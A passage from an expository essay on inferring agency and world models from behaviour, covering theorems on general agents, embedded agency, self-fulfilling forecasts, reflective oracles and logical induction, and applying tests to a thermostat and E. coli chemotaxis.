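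The agent also has to cope with changes to every relevant variable. No animal does this, though we could probably still infer part of the graph from an agent that copes with fewer changes. There are also rare exceptions, in which a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average. Changing that variable never changes the best decision, so we can't learn about it from the agent's decisions.

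### Many goals in one environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goal, and their agent does affect its environment. They describe their result as ruling out a shortcut that the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in 1991, when he argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

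The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can always see which state it is in.
- Every state is reachable from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent takes a goal as an input and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the left square, then be on the right at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.
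- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate that one can calculate from the agent's choices. The theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The mouse on the icy floor ends up where it was heading 75% of the time. Suppose it can always get back to the middle square. If it succeeds at goals of depth 101 at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the estimate of that 75% probability is off by at most about 6.5 percentage points. At depth 10,001, the error is at most about 0.65 points. Even if the mouse succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the estimate at that depth is within about 2 points. The guarantee is weak for rare events, since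 an error of one point is large when the true probability is 0.1%.

### How the proof works

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals, and its first action shows which one it is pursuing. Suppose the mouse will try to go right from the middle ten times. Before these tries, it makes a separate move, going left if it aims to end up on the right in at most $k$ of the ten tries, or right if it aims to end up there in more than $k$.

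If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, the probability of at most seven successes in ten attempts is 47%, so for $k = 7$ the best choice is "more than seven". The probability of at most eight is 76%, so for $k = 8$ the best choice is "at most eight". The mouse switches at $k = 8$, and the investigator estimates the chance of success as 8/10. With 50 attempts it would switch at 38, giving an estimate of 0.76. A mouse that makes mistakes may switch too early or too late, but the bound on its failure rate limits how far the switching point can move.

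Repeated attempts, like the varied bets in Wentworth's repair, force the agent to compare a probability with many different thresholds.

An agent with only one-step goals doesn't need to know how likely its actions are to succeed. If its goal is to be on the right at the next step, it only needs to know which action gives it the better chance. Choosing "right" would be equally correct if the two actions succeeded with probabilities of 99% and 1%, or 51% and 49%, or if both succeeded 5% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal for all one-step goals place no limit on any single probability, so such an agent can succeed without a world model in their sense.

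A second test of the method used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records let them handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's last assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The assumption may therefore be stricter than necessary, although the test environment was very small.

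Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate $\delta$ must then be below one half, because an agent that picked between the two goals by tossing a coin could otherwise qualify without revealing anything. For agents without randomness, he also shows that much simpler goals are enough. For example, one can ask the mouse whether it would rather end up on the right several times running or slip once. If it prefers four successes running to one slip, but one slip to five successes running, then

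$$P^4 \ge 1 - P \ge P^5$$

and $P$ must be between about 72% and 75%.

Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't fully see their environment shows that "containing a world model" may mean very little. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can succeed by moving at random after its first action, because random movement eventually produces the required number of attempts. It may reach its goal without being able to tell that it has. Only its first action, which chooses the likelier goal, carries information about the world. Cifuentes notes that the result could fail if the agent had to hurry, and that it does fail when all states look alike and the goals refer only to what the agent can observe.

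The theorem also requires an agent that accepts instructions. An investigator can give a household robot a goal, but she can't instruct a bacterium to end up on the right at most seven times out of ten. The requirement has a benefit, because many pairs of goal and world model fit the same behaviour, and knowing the goal avoids this ambiguity. If the agent consistently acts on a mistaken view of its world, the method recovers that view.

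Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a lamp and a bell always change together, and the agent's actions affect both. The agent can plan for any goal if it knows how often each combination follows each action. If someone cuts the wire between the lamp and the bell, the agent also needs to know which one triggered the other.

### Would a lookup table pass?

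Shah's lookup table failed because it had no entry for the reversed rules. With a second table for those rules, the program would play perfectly under both. There are at most 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares with noughts, crosses and blanks, so both tables would fit easily on a phone. For any finite list of environments, one can imagine a table that handles all of them without search or planning.

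The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't exclude such tables. Its proof needs only a small set of goals for each probability, so a list of the mouse's correct first moves for the different values of $k$ would contain the estimate of 0.8. By the theorem's standard, that list contains part of a world model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

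Garrabrant has asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question now known as the agent structure problem. The answer is no if "behaviour" means any finite list of responses and the system can be any size, because a table could store all the responses. The question is more interesting when size is limited. Even for the mouse's three squares and two actions, there are 192 possible sub-goals, 36,864 sequences of two sub-goals, and $2^{36,864}$ ways to combine those sequences into either-or goals. Many of these combinations amount to the same goal, but no physical table could have a separate row for each combination, so a system that handles them all has to calculate its answers in some way.

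*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* argues that the calculation must eventually include a search for ways to reach a goal. Its example is a program that learns to play platform games. If only jump height varies between levels, the program can measure it and adjust its habits by a fixed rule. If jumping sometimes also fires a weapon, and many such combinations are possible, the program can't store a separate rule for each. It has to work out new rules as it plays, which requires a standard for deciding which rules are better. According to the post, that standard is the program's goal, and the program has begun to plan if it can simulate its attempts before making them.

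The post calls itself highly speculative, and its weakest step is from having a standard of success to having a goal. A system could judge its new rules by how well they predict what it will see next, and so contain a search and a standard of success without trying to bring about anything in the game. The argument that a small system can't store every answer is more convincing, but it doesn't establish which method the system uses to calculate answers.

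A commenter on Shah's post suggested that making the table took goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that the table's moves were chosen according to some goal, but said that the goal need not be inside the program. Kenton and colleagues gave much the same answer for the rain sensor.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, try to exclude such systems by looking at how they process information. Some systems only react to their present input. Others have a memory but always process information in the same way. In a third class, the system's own activity changes how it processes information, and Kagan and colleagues propose that only these systems can be agents. They argue that behaviour alone can mislead, since a mimic can look like an agent and the best poker player can lose through bad luck.

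Kagan and colleagues' condition would exclude a fixed table. But one can describe a learning system either as changing its rule or as applying one fixed rule to a larger memory, the same ambiguity as with the investor and the guarantee. Kagan and colleagues reject Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then no longer be an objective feature of a system. Yet applying their own test seems to require someone to decide what counts as the rule and what counts as memory.

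### Similar models and high-level goals

In the comment that contains his formula, Wentworth also suggested that agents with different goals should use similar abstract models. A farmer, a pilot and a cricket captain want different things from tomorrow's weather, but all three think about it in terms of wind, rain and temperature. None of them tracks individual air molecules, because noise soon wipes out any one molecule's effect on the things they care about. Similarly, players of a strategy video game keep track of resources even when their plans differ, because the resources they have collected limit what they can do later. The exact positions of their units matter little in the long run because players can always move them.

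The theorem about many goals gives this suggestion some support. Any two agents that are good enough at deep goals in the same environment must encode nearly the same probabilities. But the theorem takes the list of states as given, so it doesn't explain why the agents would choose the same high-level variables. Natural latents might explain that for observers who agree on the observations. The suggestion also has exceptions, because a goal that concerns nearby details can require a more detailed model. For example, a chip designer cares about exact voltages, which most users of the chip can ignore.

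Wentworth also suggested that goals concern high-level objects, such as cars and trees, rather than individual atoms. Mr Jones wants a green lawn, and a vast number of arrangements of atoms would satisfy him equally well. This makes generality possible, because he can have a green lawn in a wet garden or a dry one, but could almost never reproduce one exact arrangement of atoms.

It also means that his goal is clear only in situations where the high-level variable is clear. If his neighbour offers him plastic turf, his past behaviour may not determine whether this counts as a green lawn. "Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency" raises the same problem for a program that learned to collect gold coins in a game and then has to act in the real world. The program might map "coin" to some real object, but its training doesn't determine which one.

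### Where the agent model breaks down

*Reducing Agents* treats "agent" as an abstraction for making predictions quickly and examines where it fails. Its first example is a robot that moves forward, scans with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue enough. Assuming that the robot wants to get rid of blue things predicts its behaviour well in an ordinary room. But if someone fits the camera with a lens that swaps blue and yellow, the robot fires at yellow things and ignores blue ones.

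The agent model might still apply if the robot wants to get rid of blue but has been fooled. We can test that by giving it a chance to correct the mistake. Mr Jones might water a healthy lawn if tinted glasses made it look brown, but once he noticed the glasses he would take them off. Nothing in the robot's program could make it remove the lens, so describing it as mistaken doesn't help predict what it will do next.

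The second example is a robot that plays Connect 4, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to get four in a row. Like Shah's program, it uses minimax. If the rules change to require five in a row, it starts to lose. If somebody blocks the top of the grid for a few seconds, it lets go of its disc anyway and doesn't detect that it has missed its turn. Shah's program adapted because it read the rules as an input, whereas this robot has the rules written into its code. Finding a search procedure inside a system therefore doesn't establish how general the system is, because the search covers only what the system's model of the game includes.

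The test is hardest to apply to people. A man on a diet may feel a strong urge to eat a biscuit in front of him. *Reducing Agents* quotes an argument that this urge isn't a preference for eating biscuits, because with no biscuit in sight he wouldn't press a button that put one in his stomach, and he would happily press a button that removed the urge. Both buttons change the means available to him but not his supposed goal, so they test the goal's generality. The results count against the goal of eating biscuits, but they fit the goal of keeping to the diet quite well. When one goal fails to predict a person's behaviour, another may still predict it.

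"Reducing Agents" claims that any agent model simpler than the robot's source code will predict wrongly in some situation. That may be true, but other abstractions also fail in some situations. The usual law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature fails when the gas turns into a liquid, so physicists state the range in which the law holds. An investigator can likewise report which goal she tested, in which environments, and where the predictions began to fail.

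She also has to work out what kind of failure it was. Suppose Mr Jones stops watering his lawn in a heatwave. He may not have noticed that the grass is dry, the tap may be stuck, or he may care more about his water bill than she assumed. In each case she can correct one part of the model and keep the rest. But if he has collapsed from heatstroke, the cause is his body temperature, which the model left out. Until he recovers, she will predict his movements better from his physiology than from what he wants for his lawn.

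## Checking how the agent models a world that contains it

In the sixth step, the investigator checks how far an agent's world model covers the agent itself. Mr Jones's model may leave out his own body. If it never occurs to him that he might collapse in the heat, he may water the lawn at noon. To test this, the investigator could tell him that his new tablets will put him to sleep for the afternoon. If he then waters in the morning, he has predicted his own behaviour and planned around it. A rain sensor, by contrast, doesn't open the valve early when its battery is dying.

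### A model that fits inside the agent

No agent can store a complete model of a world that contains it. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, the model would have to describe the agent in every detail, so that part alone would be as big as the agent. In his 2019 post *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth mentions one exception, a world with so much symmetry that it has a short exact description, but he doubts that this applies to anything like the streets of New York. Even an agent that knew the exact laws and starting state of its world might be too slow to work out most of the consequences.

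The standard theory of learning assumes that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, but a small model may leave it out. Suppose a woman thinks that a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, but it is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Once heads are ten ahead, she is about 98% sure of 60%. If she keeps tossing, tails will eventually be ten ahead and she will be just as sure of 40%, and her beliefs will keep swinging between the two forever.

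Leaving the agent out would make the model smaller, but the agent could not use that model to choose actions, because to plan it has to know which events in the model depend on its actions.

### Where the self-reference comes from

In their 2020 exchange, Shimi supposed that a perfect model of the world would refer to itself, and that abstraction might produce a simpler model that did not. Wentworth replied that abstraction introduces the self-reference. In low-level physics, events cause other events but don't refer to anything. Self-reference appears once a model leaves out enough information to fit inside a head, because the head is part of the world being modelled. Wentworth's world model has to include Wentworth, who has a world model, so the model has to contain a copy of itself.

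An agent can model a world that contains it without storing an endless series of copies. If a town map on a board in the market square showed everything in the town, it would show the board with a smaller map on it, a still smaller board on that map, and so on. The mapmaker can instead draw a dot and write "a copy of this map is here". Programmers use a similar trick to write a program that contains its own description. The program stores a rule for producing that description and produces only as much of it as it needs.

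Wentworth thinks an agent's self-model could work in the same way. The main question is then which queries the agent can answer with it, and how quickly. A visitor can find out what the copy in the square shows at the church by looking at the church on the map in front of her, but she would never finish searching for the smallest map on the board. Shimi granted that one can define such a model even if expanding it in full would take too much computation.

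He also asked why the agent couldn't treat itself as a black box. Wentworth answered that the agent would still need to know how the box's outputs depend on its inputs to predict anything its later behaviour might affect. Wentworth also wanted the agent to be able to learn about its own insides. For example, a woman who sees a scan of her brain should be able to use what it shows, but she can't if her model excludes the inside of her head.

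### A forecast that defeats itself

A harder problem arises when the world reacts to the model. Suppose a man closes a road if the public map shows it as open, and leaves it open if the map shows it as closed. Either definite forecast is then false.

The map could give a probability instead. Let $p$ be the published chance that the road will be open, and $f(p)$ the actual chance once the man has seen the forecast. The forecast is stable if

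$$f(p) = p$$

If the man closes the road with probability $p$, then $f(p) = 1 - p$, and one half is the only stable forecast. If he instead closes it with probability $p/2$, the stable forecast is two thirds. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that a stable forecast always exists if $f$ is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the actual chance jump. On a graph, the curve of $f$ starts on or above the diagonal at $p = 0$ and ends on or below it at $p = 1$, so it must meet the diagonal.

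But the man may follow a strict rule of closing the road if $p$ is above one half and leaving it open otherwise. Then the road is certain to be open if the forecast is one half or less, and certain to be closed if it is higher, so no forecast is correct. A forecast of one half becomes stable only if he responds to it by tossing a fair coin.

The map service could also toss a coin to decide whether to show "open" or "closed". This wouldn't help if the man could see the result, because he would prove the map wrong every time. Wentworth's suggestion of randomising works best in a milder case, where drivers who all follow the same recommended route fill it with traffic. A map service can then send each driver down one of several routes at random, which keeps the routes about equally quick.

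Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest another solution, which is to forecast the outcome of each possible decision. In their example, a government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. No unconditional forecast of infections can be right, for the same reason as with the road. The forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does, because publishing it affects infections only through the decision about distancing.

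An agent choosing between actions needs conditional forecasts like this anyway, but nobody else can learn from them what will happen. A driver who wants to know whether the road will be open can't find out from the forecast "open if the man leaves it alone".

### Wentworth's claim that abstraction is most of the problem

"Embedded Agency via Abstraction" claims that the problems of embedded agency mostly reduce to problems of abstraction. Wentworth offers this as an intuition and doesn't try to prove it. He goes through the four areas that Demski and Garrabrant distinguish.

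World models are the most direct case, because a map smaller than its territory has to leave things out and still answer some queries. A theory of abstraction would determine which queries a given map can answer and how small a map can be while still answering given queries. It would also explain how to combine maps, as builders do when they check maps of both the streets and the water mains before digging. Maps that affect their own territory need a standard for good forecasts, and Wentworth expects the theory of ordinary maps to supply one.

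For decisions, the difficulty is that an agent may already know which action it will take. Demski and Garrabrant use the choice between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. If the agent is certain to take the ten, the probability of taking the five is zero, and the probability of any result given that it takes the five is

$$\frac{0}{0}$$

An agent that relies on logical proofs can do worse. In ordinary logic, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that looks for proofs of what it would get from each choice. Given enough time, it proves that taking the five gets it five dollars and taking the ten gets it nothing. So it takes the five, which makes both statements true.

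Wentworth again answers with a causal model, in which one can set the agent's decision from outside, regardless of what the agent will actually do. The agent must also recognise which parts of the world its own computation controls. He leaves open how the agent should treat copies of itself, which he considers a later question for decision theory.

Wentworth calls self-improvement "hard mode" because the agent has to model the process that makes its maps and then change it. Its goals are stated in terms of the old map and may not translate to the new one. A child who wants to please Father Christmas has this problem when she learns that he isn't real. Wentworth accepts that some improvements, such as making a program run faster, don't involve abstraction, but he thinks these are usually easier.

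An agent with subsystems can no longer treat itself as a black box, because some of its parts may have goals of their own. It needs a method for finding map-makers both among its parts and in the outside world. Wentworth adds that the method must be computable, so it cannot rely on an oracle to supply the answers.

### Why accuracy is not enough

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Abram Demski raised several complications, though he didn't think Wentworth had denied them. One is that a map is useful partly because of how it affects the territory, so whoever chooses the map has to watch for self-fulfilling forecasts that lead to disaster.

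A bank run shows how serious this can be. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank, which its readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example the chance of a run, given a published forecast of $p$, is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\left(p - 0.1\right)\left(p - 0.6\right)\left(p - 0.9\right)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all stable. Each would be perfectly accurate if the newspaper published it, so a standard that rewards only accuracy would rate them equally, even though the bank would much prefer 10%.

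Demski's next point is that a forecaster who wants a high score may manipulate the world to get it. Normally a good scoring rule makes honesty the best policy. One common rule charges a penalty of $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't. Suppose, with simpler numbers, that the chance of a run is 20% plus half the published forecast. The only stable forecast is then 40%, and its average penalty is

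$$0.4 \times 0.6^2 + 0.6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.24$$

If the newspaper announces that there is no chance of a run, the actual chance is 20% and the average penalty is 0.2. The false forecast gets the better score because it calms the readers and makes the outcome easier to predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind fails in some cases, and that under fairly mild conditions the forecast with the best score is almost never the honest one. In their simulations, errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common. For events with two possible outcomes, they can design rules that make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, provided that the forecast's influence is limited, but this is impossible for events with more than two outcomes.

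The problem disappears if the forecaster doesn't try to exploit its own influence. Suppose it starts with a forecast of 0%, sees that the chance of a run is 20%, and publishes that. The chance rises to 30%, and when it publishes 30%, the chance rises to 35%. If it keeps updating this way, its forecasts approach 40%. The problem still counts against Wentworth's hope of taking the standard for self-referential maps from the theory of ordinary ones. The same scoring rule rewards honesty when the forecast has no influence and dishonesty when it does, so the theory also has to specify how the map-maker uses the score.

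### Uncertainty that knowledge cannot remove

Demski's most far-reaching worry is that self-reference may change what a belief is. A forecast of one half for a coin toss reflects ignorance, and a better view of the toss would improve it. For the road, one half may be the best possible forecast even for someone who knows everything about the man, because any other forecast would make itself false. Demski thinks these may be two fundamentally different things that are both called "probability".

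Reflective oracles treat them as the same. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines one that answers questions of the form "Is program $M$ more likely than $p$ to output 1?", where $M$ may itself consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals $p$, it may answer at random.

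Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability of outputting 1 were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction. A probability below one half leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle must therefore answer yes half the time, and the program must output 1 half the time.

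The oracle also removes the strict rule that made the road unpredictable. If the man has to ask the oracle whether the road is more likely than not to be open, he gets a random answer when the probability is exactly one half, and that answer can replace the coin toss. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose with such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium against one another. No agent needs special treatment in the theory, because each is just another program in the others' world.

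But Demski and Garrabrant note that these agents, like AIXI, need unlimited processing power. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) observes that a computation that keeps revising its answers can approach some reflective oracles, but that the assumption that all the players use the same one is hard to justify. An oracle also violates Wentworth's requirement that the theory be computable.

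*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves them day by day. Each probability is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The method has to set prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited amount at risk can make unlimited profits.

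The statement "on day $n$, the price of this statement will be below 80 cents" refers to its own price. If the price is below 80 cents, the statement is true, so traders buy, and if the price is higher, the statement is false, so they sell. As $n$ grows, the price approaches 80 cents, sometimes just above and sometimes just below, and no efficient trader can tell which it will be.

A map that worked like this would publish forecasts for the road that got ever closer to one half. The man with the strict rule would still make each day's forecast wrong, but the long-run share of days the road was open would keep returning to about half. Logical induction therefore ensures that nobody can profit forever from the errors, even when no correct forecast exists.

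Wentworth was more confident than Demski that beliefs would still look like probabilities, although he thought the right interpretation of them was missing. He suspected it would come from studying how to throw away information, and gave an example without self-reference. A woman rolls a 3 and a 5, and wants to forget the sum but remember as much else as possible. One commenter's solution is to pick, for every other possible sum, a random pair of dice values that adds up to it, add the real pair, and remember only this list, with each sum's usual probability attached. She then knows that if the sum was 8, the dice were 3 and 5, but not whether it was 8. Her best memory contains deliberate randomness, as the best forecast for the road does, which suggests a connection between the two problems, but nothing in the dice example reacts to what she believes.

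### One decision or a whole life

Wentworth and Demski disagreed most deeply about where to start. Wentworth had put off questions about improvement, whereas Demski considered an agent's trust in its successors and future self central. He argued that an agent with limited time to think can't expect to get any single decision right, so a theory of rationality should be about how the agent improves. He compared an agent to a flow through a fluid.

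The bank example shows why the history can matter, since the stable forecasts alone don't determine which one the newspaper will reach. A newspaper that keeps replacing its forecast with the chance that resulted from the previous one ends up at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above.

Wentworth replied that one should first understand a system that takes in information, calculates for a while and makes one decision. People knew that cats have goals, and knew some of those goals, long before anyone understood how cats evolved. Cats also have short lives and a limited ability to learn, so a theory about unlimited improvement doesn't describe them well. Demski thought this overstated the case, since cats do learn and don't get everything right the first time, but he agreed that Wentworth should keep working on abstraction if he was making progress.

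Logical induction illustrates both positions. It has a form of self-trust, because in the long run its current estimate of a quantity matches what it expects to estimate later. An agent without this property would have reason to distrust its own future thinking. But Garrabrant and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take, and that their method doesn't make decisions. The guarantees offer no assurance about anything a cat might believe in its lifetime. The self-trust also concerns only beliefs, so it doesn't ensure that a future self will keep the same goals.

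### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues build decisions into the theory. Their self-predicting agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. These agents' predictions can become accurate only if they give the true universe some weight in their beliefs from the start, a condition known as a *grain of truth*.

This is hard to arrange when agents predict one another. Suppose two players each have a list of policies the other might follow. The first player's best policy, given her list, may not be on the second player's list. If he adds it, his own best policy may change to one that isn't on hers, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a prediction model, the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, whose hypotheses can include universes with agents that use the same model. This avoids the regress without a reflective oracle.

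Self-prediction also changes how their agents choose. Suppose two copies of a program each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. A program gets more by defecting whatever its copy does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory. But an agent that predicts its own action along with its copy's expects the two to match, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. People have long disputed whether this is rational, because the agent's choice is evidence about its copy's choice but doesn't cause it. Wentworth had left this question for later.

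The theory includes the agent in its own model, but the model is still large because the agent starts with every computable universe among its hypotheses. Such an agent is therefore an ideal for embedded agents to approximate, much as AIXI is for agents outside their world.

A proposal from 2026 defines an agent's goals as the events that are likely in its model of itself, but only if the agent acts to make them happen. For example, a woman expects to be at her desk by nine, and this is a goal because she won't be there unless she gets up and goes. She also expects the sun to rise, but that isn't a goal because it doesn't depend on her. If the definition worked, an investigator could read a system's goals from its self-model instead of fitting a utility function to its behaviour.

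As it stands, the definition includes some things that aren't goals and leaves out some that are. The woman will probably wear down her shoes by walking to work, and this also depends on her actions, but it isn't a goal. A man who trains for months for a race he expects to lose still wants to win it.

### What the three parts presuppose

The test with $\tau$ and $\omega$ compares a high-level model with a low-level system that must stay the same whichever model the investigator writes down. It does, as long as she keeps her notes private. She can treat the published map as another variable in the system, see that it shows one half, and correctly predict that the man with the strict rule will leave the road open. So she can use abstraction, generality and goal-directedness to recognise an embedded agent without solving any problem of self-reference, much as people recognised that cats have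 goals.

The agent has no such position outside the system. When it changes its map, it changes the world the map describes. The test doesn't determine which of several accurate maps the agent should prefer, or what it should do when none is accurate. The three parts presuppose that it copes with this somehow. Generality requires it to reach its goal in many environments, some of which contain people who react to what it predicts. If Mr Jones's neighbour turns off the water whenever she expects him to use it, he has to predict her predictions of him. Wentworth's sentence requires him to succeed but doesn't explain how he could.

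## The tests applied to a thermostat, a bacterium and a market

Mr Jones is a convenient example because everyone agrees that he is an agent. The six steps are more useful for systems that people disagree about, such as thermostats, bacteria and financial markets.

### A thermostat

A simple wall thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a switch when the temperature falls below the setting, say 20 degrees. The natural boundary is the box on the wall, which leaves the heater and the room outside. The input is the temperature and the output is "on" or "off".

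In the high-level model, the heater is on whenever the room is below 20 degrees. This model correctly predicts whether the heater is on if someone opens a window or thirty guests arrive. It fails if someone holds a lit match under the thermostat, because the strip responds to the air next to it, not to the whole room.

Kenton and colleagues test whether the switching depends on its consequences by imagining that the heater is changed so that it cools the room. At 19 degrees the thermostat turns the heater on and the room cools to 18, so the heater stays on and the room keeps getting colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by their definition. If its designers had known about the change, they would probably have connected the switch the other way round, so the thermostat together with its designers counts as an agent.

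These results don't conflict, because one is about the box alone and the other is about the box together with its manufacturer. An investigator who examines the box for an afternoon finds no decision in it. If she tells the manufacturer about new kinds of heater over two years, she finds that it changes the design to suit what the switch does. This explains why the thermostat normally keeps rooms warm, but it doesn't help her predict what the box already on her wall will do after the rewiring.

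*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also rejects the thermostat as an agent, for a slightly different reason. The thermostat senses the effect of its own switching but can't revise its setting or its rule, so the paper calls it a delegated system rather than a delegated agent.

Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, place the thermostat on a "knife edge", a borderline case of goal-directedness, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". The thermostat scores high on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and one switch position always leaves it nearer to 20 degrees than the other. The thermostat always picks that position, so it scores 1 bit. After the rewiring it always picks the worse position and still scores 1 bit, like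 the mouse that always ran away from the cheese.

The thermostat regulates the room's temperature despite frost, draughts and the body heat of guests, but it does so with a single rule, so this is weak evidence of generality. It has no self-model, because no part of it could detect that someone had rewired the heater.

### How *E. coli* swims towards food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a single cell about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims towards some chemicals, called attractants, and away from others, a behaviour called chemotaxis. The natural boundary is the cell's outer surface, including the six to eight flagella, rigid filaments it rotates to swim.

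When the flagella turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell tumbles, which points it in a new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, a run lasts about 1 second on average and a tumble about 0.1 seconds. The cell swims at 20 to 60 micrometres a second and covers about 35 micrometres in an average run. Collisions with water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in 10 seconds, so it can't swim straight for long.

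The chemistry that links attractants to tumbling works as follows:

1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors, which are proteins that cross the cell's membrane. *E. coli* has five kinds, and *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* reports that two of them, Tar and Tsr, are much more abundant than the rest.
2. Binding makes CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, less active.
3. CheA's job is to add phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. When CheA is less active, less CheY carries phosphate.
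4. CheY with phosphate moves through the cell to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. With less of it, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs are longer.

A further enzyme, CheZ, constantly removes the phosphate, so the amount of CheY that carries it follows CheA's activity with only a short delay.

If this were the whole system, a cell surrounded by plenty of attractant would almost never tumble. The cell avoids this by adapting. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to inactive receptors, which makes them more active, and CheB removes methyl groups from active ones. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports that receptors respond to attractant in under 0.1 seconds, while methylation takes roughly 1 to 30 seconds. The methylation level therefore lags behind the current concentration and acts as a short-term memory of recent concentrations.

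A simplified equation shows why the tumbling rate returns to normal. Let $a$ be CheA's activity, $m$ the average number of methyl groups on a receptor, and $a_0$ the activity at which CheR and CheB balance each other. Then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k\,(a_0 - a)$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. When attractant arrives, $a$ falls below $a_0$, so $m$ rises. This pushes $a$ back up until it equals $a_0$ again. The concentration doesn't appear in the equation, so the final activity is the same at any steady concentration. As *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* notes, a cell that adapts perfectly responds only to differences in concentration and not to its absolute level.

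### What the high-level model leaves out

The high-level model of the bacterium is that it makes longer runs when conditions have improved over the last few seconds and shorter runs when they have got worse. This is enough to move it towards food, although the cell doesn't steer. Suppose it swims at 35 micrometres a second, and its average run lasts 1.2 seconds towards the food and 0.8 seconds away from it. (These run times are invented.) In one run each way, it swims 42 micrometres towards the food and 28 away from it. With two tumbles, this takes 2.2 seconds, so the cell moves towards the food at

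$$\frac{42 - 28}{2.2} \approx 6.4 \text{ micrometres per second}$$

or about 0.4 millimetres a minute.

The model discards the steady concentration, the kinds of receptor, the number of methyl groups and the position of every molecule. It doesn't contain the direction of the food either, because the cell's chemistry responds to recent changes in concentration, not to differences between one side of the cell and the other.

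Experiments support the model for many interventions. After a sudden increase in attractant, the cell tumbles less and then returns to its earlier rate. *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races* reports that the return takes a few seconds after a small change and about ten minutes after a large dose of the amino acid aspartate. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports that the cell still adapted when biologists changed the amount of CheR, although such changes affect both the adaptation time and the steady amount of CheY with phosphate. An investigator can therefore translate "change the amount of CheR" into "change the recovery time and the usual tumbling rate" and keep the rest of the model.

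### Attractants without food value

MeAsp, a chemical similar to aspartate that the cell can't digest, could serve like the rewired heater to test whether the bacterium's swimming depends on its consequences. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Neumann, Vladimirov et al., 2014) used it alongside several real nutrients. The same receptor, Tar, detects aspartate and MeAsp, and the cell responds to both. Tar's signal doesn't depend on whether the molecule ever becomes food, whereas a mouse given cheese made of wax would probably lose interest after a few bites.

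Their method provides a second test. They fixed the cells to glass, washed attractant over them for up to 45 minutes, and used fluorescent labels on CheY and CheZ to measure how active CheA was. The cells couldn't swim, but the signal that controls tumbling still responded to the attractant. A mouse held in place would also still smell cheese, but it would presumably stop trying to walk. In the bacterium, CheY acts directly on the motors, so there is no separate stage at which the cell could stop acting on the signal.

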